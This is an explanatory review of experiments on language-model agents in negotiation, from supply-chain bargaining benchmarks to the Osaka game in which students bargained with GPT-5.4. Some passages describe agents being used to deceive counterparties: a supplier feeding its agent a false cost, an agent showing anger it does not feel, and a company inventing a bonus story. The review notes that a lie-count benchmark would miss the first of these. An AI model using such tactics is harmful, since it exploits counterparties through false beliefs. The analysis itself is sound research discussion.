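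A supplier and a retailer negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing how many units customers would buy. The researchers formed eight groups, each with three supplier agents and three retailer agents, and varied the costs from one negotiation to the next. The agents reached agreement more readily than people had, so the supplier and the retailer together earned more of the available profit, but the split between them could be more unequal. As production costs rose, suppliers' margins shrank more with the models than with people because the models accepted less profitable deals.

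The study compares how the two sides did in deals between models, so it doesn't show whether models took more than people. The researchers call the agents' readiness to agree myopic because the agents treated any agreement as better than none. If failure brings nothing, this is the right approach to a single offer on the last turn, but it is a mistake earlier, when refusing a poor offer may bring a better one. People refuse more often, sometimes out of pride and sometimes because waiting can get them a better deal.

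In one version of the experiment, the researchers misled agents into believing that their costs were higher than they were. Suppliers earned more, retailers earned less, and total profit fell. Taken literally, this means that a supplier can earn more by lying to its own agent.

Suppose a unit costs the supplier 30 dollars to make and sells in the shop for 100. An agent that knows the real cost and aims to split the margin evenly asks the retailer for 65 dollars. If the supplier tells the agent that the cost is 50, the agent asks for 75, and the supplier earns 45 dollars per unit instead of 35. The retailer's margin falls from 35 dollars to 25, so it has less reason to risk stocking unsold units and orders fewer. The supplier's extra profit per unit comes from the retailer, and the smaller order reduces the total profit the two could have shared.

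This is exploitation, since the retailer pays more because of a false belief about the supplier's costs. But the lie comes from the supplier, and the agent only repeats it. The lie count in *PieArena* would not include it, because the agent's statements match its private instructions. The same trick works with a human salesperson who doesn't know the true cost, but a company that runs thousands of negotiations through one agent could use it in all of them by changing a single number.

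### Which results newer models have overtaken

The language models in these studies were all several generations old by late 2026, so the findings about their abilities have gone out of date fastest. In the clearest example, Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed people in Qian and colleagues' chip game, then edged ahead of them in *Choose Your Agent* after the researchers improved its instructions. The earlier result therefore reflected its instructions as much as the model's ability.

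Larger models seem to have overtaken people at finding trades, at least when they bargain with copies of themselves, as GPT-5 and two other models did in *PieArena*. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations and found that more capable models created more value. This contradicts the claim in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models don't negotiate better. The finding rests on far more evidence, but the study measured the two sides' combined profit rather than how closely a model's concessions resemble a person's.

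The readiness to agree seems to have lasted longer. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of talks. *TERMS Bench*, which tested 13 models against simulated opponents, found that the most advanced ones almost always closed a deal but differed in how much of the surplus they captured. A high rate of agreement is a strength only when every possible deal beats the fallback. In *PieArena*, 83 models failed the screening by closing a deal they should have refused.

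GPT-5 passed that screening and did well against students in the property sale, so the strongest models are no longer as easy to exploit as GPT-4o's generous offers suggest. People's best result against a recent model is still the tie in the job negotiation, for which students had time to prepare. Tests in which models bargain only with each other can't show whether GPT-5's successors would do better in the job negotiation, because those tests include no prepared human opponent.

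## What people concede when they know they face a machine

The students who bargained with GPT-5 knew that it was a machine, which may have changed how they bargained. People who know this might concede more, because they trust a computer's arithmetic or see no point in getting angry at it, or less, because they feel no duty to be fair to something that can't spend the money. There is evidence for both. People offer a machine less than they offer a person, but they refuse its lopsided offers no more often than a person's, and they refuse far fewer of them if its earnings may go to somebody else.

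### Anger, guilt and avoidance

Gerben Van Kleef and colleagues found that people concede more to an angry opponent and less to a happy one when they believe the opponent is human. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) later repeated the experiment with people who knew they were bargaining with a computer, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*.

The 150 participants, recruited from a business school, each sold a batch of mobile phones to an agent, negotiating the price, the warranty and the service contract. The best possible deal earned the seller 760 points, and failing to reach a deal earned none. The agent made the same six offers in the same order whatever the person did. After the person's first, third and fifth offers, it displayed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in a typed message or on an animated face.

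| Agent's display | People analysed | Average points people gave up between their first and last offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 41 | 151 |
| No emotion | 45 | 100 |
| Happiness | 40 | 48 |

People conceded about three times as much to the angry agent as to the happy one, a statistically significant difference. Neither agent differed significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.16 in both cases), so the experiment does not show that an angry agent does better than a neutral one. The effect was about the same whether the agent expressed emotion through text or through its face.

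The table leaves out 24 people who settled before the sixth round, on the grounds that they probably weren't taking the task seriously. This removed at least eight people from the group that saw a happy face and at most four from the group that saw an angry one, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

De Melo and colleagues think people read anger as a sign that the other side has little room to move. If so, the tactic is exploitation, because the agent would have shown the same anger at a generous offer, so its anger didn't reflect its limits. The experiment had no human opponents, so it can't show whether anger works as well for a machine as for a person. The same team later found that emotional displays in a cooperation game tended to have a stronger effect when people believed another person controlled the displays.

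Research on guilt gives more reason to expect people to be tough. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) reached the conclusion in their title, *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied decisions about whether to cooperate. People expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated less with them when this served their own interests, and only then. They felt guilty about exploiting a human but not an AI. So they took advantage of the cooperation they expected from AI agents, and weren't hostile to machines in general.

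Some people would rather not bargain with a machine at all. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) used a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Its 480 participants included responders who could choose to face a human, a human with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI acting for a human who took no part. Many preferred a human even when this cost them money, according to a summary in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). The autonomous AI was acting for a person, so these responders can't have avoided it just because its earnings would go to waste. But a preference for human opponents doesn't show how much people concede when they bargain with a machine.

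### What two selfish players would do

Fu and colleagues measured this directly, using a game for which theory gives an exact prediction. Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages. The first mover proposes a split, which the second mover can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first mover can then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If the second mover refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Points lose value at each stage, so delay reduces what the players can earn.

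Economists solve such games backwards, from the last stage to the first. Suppose points keep a fraction *d* of their value from one stage to the next, and both players care only about their own points and accept any offer at least as good as refusing.

In the last stage, the first mover can keep everything, because the second mover gets nothing by refusing. In the middle stage, getting everything later is worth *d* to the first mover, so the second mover has to offer *d* and keeps 1 − *d*. At the start, that 1 − *d* is worth only *d*(1 − *d*) to the second mover, so the first mover offers that amount and the second mover accepts immediately. When *d* is 0.5, the offer is 25 per cent of the pie, the largest share the second mover gets at any value of *d*.

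Fu and colleagues made waiting worse for the second mover. At each stage, the first mover's points kept 60 per cent of their value and the second mover's kept 40 per cent. With different rates, the formula becomes *d*₂(1 − *d*₁), where *d*₁ is the first mover's rate and *d*₂ the second mover's.

| Stage | Who proposes | Offer to the other player | What the proposer keeps | Value of the proposer's share at the start |
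|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | First mover | 0 | 100 | 36 |
| 2 | Second mover | 60 | 40 | 16 |
| 1 | First mover | 16 | 84 | 84 |

The second mover has to offer 60 points in stage 2 because they are worth 36 to the first mover, the same as 100 points in stage 3. The 40 points the second mover keeps are worth 16 to them in stage 1, so a selfish first mover opens by offering 16.

Only two of the 390 opening offers people made in Fu and colleagues' experiment were 16 or lower. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, who first ran this version of the game in 1989, found that moving first helped, but that people also turned down offers in ways that suggested they cared about fairness. The benchmark of 16 is still useful, because any amount a first mover offers above it reflects either a wish to be fair or a fear of being refused.

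### Bargaining with GPT-5.4 in Osaka

The experiment took place in a laboratory at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants, mostly students. Each played ten rounds and was paid for one, chosen at random, at 40 yen a point. The computer drew new roles every round.

A third of the participants played against each other. The researchers told another third that they were playing against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. The last third also knew they faced GPT-5.4, but each had a 50 per cent chance of being paid for their own points and a 50 per cent chance of being paid for the points an agent had earned in the same role against somebody else. Driving a hard bargain with the agent could therefore reduce another participant's pay, and 24 of the 26 people in this group said afterwards that they had known this.

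The players sent only numbers, so they could not lie. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the rules and told it to earn as many points as possible, without suggesting a strategy. The table shows earnings in points after the loss from delay. The last row is the average of the two rows above it, since people played each role equally often.

| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose earnings might pay a participant |
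|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| People's earnings as first mover | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's earnings as second mover | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| People's earnings over both roles | 44.7 | 46.5 | 47.9 |

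### Lower offers to the machine

People offered GPT-5.4 about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, a statistically significant difference, and proposed an even split a third as often. This supports the view that people are tougher on machines.

If people offered less only because a machine has no use for money, they should have offered more when the payment rule let the agent's points go to a participant, but the average offer barely changed. They may instead have expected a machine to settle for less, since it has no pride to hurt. People who faced GPT-5.4 were slightly more likely than people in human pairs to say they had tried to find the lowest offer the other side would accept, although this difference was only marginally significant. The rule may also have been too weak to change people's offers, because 15 of the 26 said it had not influenced their decisions much.

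Fu and colleagues suggest that moving first was such a strong position that it left little room for concern about others. This doesn't explain much, because the rules gave the first mover the same strength in all three conditions, and the bigger first-mover advantage measured against GPT-5.4 partly consists of the low offers it is meant to explain.

The average offer people made, 38.2 points, was close to the most profitable one, because GPT-5.4 often refused much lower offers. In a separate test, the researchers asked it 100 times how it would respond to each possible offer. It accepted 24 points 30 per cent of the time, 30 points 62 per cent, 34 points 84 per cent and 38 points 98 per cent. When it refused, it usually offered the first mover 60 points in the next stage, which were worth 36. At these rates, a first mover would average about 57 points by offering 30, about 61 by offering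 34 or 38, and 50 by offering an even split. The theoretical offer of 16 would bring not much more than 36, because GPT-5.4 would nearly always refuse it.

GPT-5.4 usually lost points by refusing offers. In 40 of the 41 rounds in which it turned down a person's opening offer, its own counter-offer would have left it with less than the offer it refused. It was instructed to care only about points, and an agent that did so would have accepted. People who tried to exploit a supposedly compliant machine met roughly the same resistance they would have met from a person.

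### Refusing the machine's offers

When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. When the researchers asked it to explain such an offer, a typical answer was that the other side could get at most 16 points by refusing, because 100 points in the last stage are worth 16. This is wrong because the second mover could also ask for all 100 points in stage 2, where they are worth 40. The figure of 16 matches the theoretical answer only because of the rates the researchers chose.

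A counter-offer could bring a person at most 40 points, so refusing an offer of 40 could never gain them anything. People still refused 14 per cent of GPT-5.4's offers below 50, about the same as the 15 per cent they refused from each other. When the agent's earnings might go to another participant, they refused only 3 of 126 such offers, compared with 18 of 129 without that rule. This difference was also significant in a regression that allowed for each person making several decisions.

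Refusing cost people less under this rule, because their own points counted towards their pay only half the time. They still refused less, which makes the result more convincing. The most likely reason is that refusing, which usually punishes the person who made the offer, could here take money from a participant who had done nothing wrong. In the plain GPT-5.4 condition, the agent lost points that nobody would have received.

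There is some evidence that people became more lenient towards the machine with practice. In the last five rounds, but not the first five, people were significantly more likely to accept an offer below 50 from GPT-5.4 than from a person. In the survey, people in human pairs were more likely to say they had rejected or retaliated against unfair offers, and they reported more anger and disappointment. These results contradict the researchers' prediction that people would be less forgiving of an AI.

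The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-5.4 offered 40 nearly every time, while people's offers varied and fell by about a point per round. The researchers controlled for the size of the offer, but GPT-5.4's offers varied too little to give them much to compare.

All 18 people who refused an opening offer from GPT-5.4 then made a counter-offer that left them worse off than accepting, compared with 11 of the 15 who refused one from a person. This difference is weak evidence that people punish machines, because GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40, and any counter-offer to 40 that left it even one point would count as a loss for the person.

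### Who earned more

Unlike most of the others, this experiment also had people play the same game against each other. Across both roles, people averaged 46.5 points against GPT-5.4 and 44.7 against another person. The difference is small and the researchers did not test it, but it gives no sign that people did worse against the machine.

The gain came when people moved first. In that role they earned 4.9 points more against GPT-5.4 than against a person, but their lower offers seem to have contributed little. GPT-5.4 refused 15 per cent of people's opening offers, while people refused 12 per cent, and the extra refusals roughly cancelled out what people saved by offering less.

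The more important difference was that GPT-5.4 kept the talks going after a refusal, whereas an offended person often let them collapse. In human pairs, when the second mover refused the opening offer, neither player got anything in 11 of 15 rounds. When GPT-5.4 refused, it counteroffered about 58 points on average, worth about 35. It did this in 20 of 130 rounds, so accepting those offers would add about 5 points to a first mover's average, roughly the whole gain.

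Fu and colleagues don't report what GPT-5.4 earned, but a rough estimate is possible for the rounds in which it moved first. People accepted 112 of its 130 opening offers, which earned it about 52 points per round across all 130. To match the 56.3 points that people earned as first movers against it, it would have needed about 33 points from each of the other 18 rounds, but people's counter-offers in those rounds averaged 19 points, worth under 12 to the agent. GPT-5.4 therefore probably earned less than people did in the same role.

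### Disclosing the machine, and the person behind it

In the Osaka experiment, the opponent's label and behaviour changed together. People facing GPT-5.4 knew it was a machine and also saw it offer the same 40 points round after round. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to tell some people that their human opponent was an AI, or that their AI opponent was human.

Godazgar and colleagues labelled some of the people in their three-player game "AI". When a player faced one opponent labelled "AI" and one labelled human, the average opening offer to the "AI" was about 0.8 points lower, out of 12. When both opponents had the same label, the gap between the "AI" and human groups was 0.5 points, or 4 per cent of the total, close to the 3.5 per cent in Osaka. The label alone is enough to lower offers, and the gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. It also seems to be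 larger when people can choose between a human and a machine, which a customer haggling with a company's agent usually can't do.

Studies disagree on how people respond to a machine's offers. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people playing repeated ultimatum games rejected unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. But in imagined consumer negotiations by Shen and Jin, people adjusted their counter-offers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they thought it was better informed. Both results may be right. An algorithm selling a used car might know the market, so deferring to it makes some sense, but it has no such advantage in deciding how to split a pile of points. If so, people defer most to machines in the kind of negotiation where companies gain most from it.

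Telling people that a machine is bargaining for someone does not reliably remove the penalty for being a machine. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were independent agents and others that they might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions. Players labelled "Human" earned £0.160 more per round than those labelled "AI" under the first description and £0.148 more under the second. The researchers had predicted a clearly smaller gap under the second description. They found little sign of this, though they couldn't quite rule out a modest effect.

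This largely fits the Osaka results, where the chance that the agent's points would pay somebody also did not raise people's offers. It did make them refuse less, but the three-player game gave people little occasion for a costly refusal, since any two players could make a deal without the third. The Osaka rule was also more concrete, because the agent's points could become money for someone in the same experiment, whereas Godazgar and colleagues only described a person in the background.

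Fu and colleagues included this condition because commercial agents negotiate for firms and other people. But the beneficiary in their experiment was a fellow participant, and a supplier haggling with a supermarket's agent may not feel the same reluctance to take the supermarket's money. A company could try to create that reluctance by telling customers that an employee's bonus depends on the agent's deals. At the Osaka acceptance rates, this message would raise what an agent gets from opening offers of 40 by about 7 points per round, without subtracting what it would have recovered after a refusal. If no employee's pay depended on the deals, the agent would be gaining from a false belief, and customers could not tell this from its offers.
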